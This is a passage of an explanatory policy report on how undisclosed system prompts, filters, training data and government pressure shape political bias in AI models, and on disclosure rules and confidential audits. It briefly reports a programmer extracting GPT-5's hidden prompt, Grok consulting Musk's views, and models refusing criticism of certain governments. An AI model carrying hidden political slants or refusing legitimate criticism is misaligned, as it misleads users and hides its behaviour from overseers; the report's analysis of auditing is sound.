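Published prompts can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, forbid any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Presumably the model had been bringing them up too often, but the prompt doesn't explain why. Similarly, an instruction to be balanced about politics shows what the developer wants, and perhaps that the model needed the instruction, but not which way the model leans without it.

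A hidden prompt can be present even when users think they control the instructions. Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date when he used it through the API, although he had not supplied the date. Another programmer got the model to produce what appears to be a hidden prompt, with settings for the length of its answers. That text contained nothing political, but many studies of bias use APIs because researchers can write the system prompt themselves, and at least with GPT-5 they may not have written all of it.

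### What European law brings into the open

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Under the European Commission's template, a large company lists the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it collected text from, ranked by amount of content, and gives the total quantity of text only in broad bands.

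The law limits the detail to protect trade secrets. A summary could show that a developer collected text from a Chinese state news agency's website, but not how much of that text remained after filtering or how many times the developer trained the model on it. It would also leave out the copies of state media text on unrelated sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of it.

Regulators can learn more than the public can. The Act requires developers to keep technical documents that the EU's AI Office can request. These documents cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model was designed to optimize, and methods for detecting bias in the data. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this information. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency,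 but most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, not from training data.

The code's safety chapter covers severe risks, including harmful manipulation of people's beliefs on a large scale. This might apply to a company that secretly used a popular chatbot to swing an election, but it is much less clear that it would apply to a model with a mild, consistent preference for one government.

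### The case for secrecy

Companies give several reasons for withholding information, some stronger than others. Competition is a good reason to protect a training method or an expensive dataset, because a rival could copy it. The risk of lawsuits is another, because a detailed list of sources could help people sue for copyright infringement. Authors and publishers have already sued developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also suggest that reporting a model's risks may expose a company to claims from customers.

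These incentives cannot fully explain the secrecy, since IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency is largely a matter of choice. IBM is an imperfect comparison, because it sells mainly to businesses and estimated that its model cost only $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a consumer product has more to lose from disclosure. But competition is hardly a reason to hide a rule about political answers, since a rival would gain little from learning that a chatbot declines to criticize the king of Thailand.

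Security is a better reason to hide the exact workings of a filter. If a company published every blocked phrase, people who wanted help with a weapon could reword their requests to avoid the filter. The company could still publish the categories it blocks and state whether they include criticism of a government. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for that topic.

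Developers can also argue that published tests soon become useless because companies train their models on the questions. The usual answer is to publish the method and some examples, and have an independent tester write new questions for each audit. Secrecy about training data makes the problem worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether a good score reflects the model's general behaviour or practice on the test. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

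### Biases the developer does not know about

These arguments all concern information that the company has. Someone at xAI knew about the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, and a duty to publish every prompt would have exposed it if the company had complied. If xAI is right that Grok's habit of consulting Musk was unintended, that duty would not have exposed the habit, because there was no instruction for xAI to publish. Nor would it have exposed the preferences that spread from model to model in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

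Anthropic's record shows how far a model's behaviour can diverge from its developer's disclosed policy. Anthropic met all four of the index's indicators on behaviour policy for Claude 4, yet the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated restrictive and permissive governments very differently in the Oversight Board's test. The published policy wasn't necessarily dishonest, because the people who wrote it may not have known that the model would behave this way.

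Publication rules, whistleblower protection and penalties for false statements can deal with a company that withholds what it knows about its model's biases, but somebody has to test the model to find biases that the developer has never noticed. A law that requires only disclosure may even discourage a company from testing, since it would have to report whatever it found.

### Government requests and notices to users

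The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish the government requests they receive about a model's output, and how they responded, at every stage from training to regular reviews after release. It also wants them to have a public policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law. Google, Meta and X already publish some information about government requests to remove content.

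The Board also recommends telling users when a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the restriction and the country concerned. Meta set a precedent in 2024, when it began telling users if it had removed their posts because of a government request.

When a company removes a post at someone's request, it has a record of who asked and can cite it in a notice to the user. Similar notices would work for filters, which can record why they blocked a question. DeepSeek's servers already send the user's browser a code when they block an answer, so the company would only have to display its meaning in plain language. A refusal that comes from the model's weights is harder to explain. The developer may not know whether a law, a training example or an accident caused it,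 and the model's own explanation is unreliable. A notice written by the model could mislead users by making a guess look like an official statement.

Counting government requests has a similar weakness. A Chinese company that follows a national standard can train a model to refuse without receiving an individual request, and the American developers whose models picked up phrases from Chinese state media may never have received one from the Chinese government. Both could truthfully report zero requests. The Board's other recommendation, that companies look for and correct restrictive speech rules their models have learned by accident, is therefore just as important. The Board also wants companies to describe their approach in the documents they give to business customers, who might otherwise pass on a restriction without knowing.

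Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country where it is illegal. AI companies could do the same with a filter or a system prompt that depends on the user's location. Changing the weights of a shared model would apply the restriction in every country, which is a good reason to keep legal restrictions out of training where the law allows.

### Audit laws and accords

Recent American measures on AI audits and transparency mostly concern safety in a narrow sense. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these by the number of deaths or serious injuries, or by damage of more than $1 billion, so a model's consistent bias towards one party or government would not qualify.

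An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 would help with value bias only to the extent that it required auditors to examine political answers. If auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, and the plan deals with weapons and cyberattacks, the company can pass with a heavily slanted model. California's auditor registry can help customers find a qualified auditor, but somebody still has to commission a test of political bias.

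The White House accord of September 2026 has similar limits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The commitments could extend to political bias, but a company could presumably leave that subject out of the auditor's instructions.

The federal purchasing memo M-26-04 is the clearest exception to developers' secrecy. It lets agencies ask vendors for system prompts and tests of political bias, but it applies only to what the government buys.

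### Confidential access for auditors

If developers have legitimate secrets and the public has a legitimate interest in bias, one compromise is to let auditors see the secrets but publish only their conclusions. Casper and colleagues suggest, for example, that an auditor could test a model's internals through a restricted connection that prevents downloading the weights, or work on the company's premises under a contract that forbids disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes secure access to information that companies don't publish, although its main concern is safety and security.

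An auditor looking for value bias may learn more from a developer's records than from the model's weights. These records include the history of system prompts, the filter categories, the instructions for people who write and grade example answers, and the government requests received. Most of this is ordinary text that takes no special computing power to examine. Checking that the published prompt matched the one in use would have exposed the gap in xAI's record in July 2025.

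When a developer's documents don't explain a model's value biases, access to its weights and earlier versions becomes important. An auditor could compare the model before and after post-training to see when a preference appeared, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. Experiments with planted biases suggest that such access helps in some cases and makes little difference in others, so a report that finds no bias should describe the tests and how likely they were to detect a bias of a given size.

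Readers cannot repeat a confidential audit, so they have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for payment and future access. Public funding or random assignment of auditors would reduce that dependence. The contract should let the auditor publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval, leaving out only details that would expose a real secret. The auditor should also publish the comparison it used, such as how often a model refuses the same request about different leaders.

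A government regulator is not an adequate substitute for an independent auditor. Chinese inspectors already have this kind of confidential access, but they use it to check that models meet the state's content requirements.
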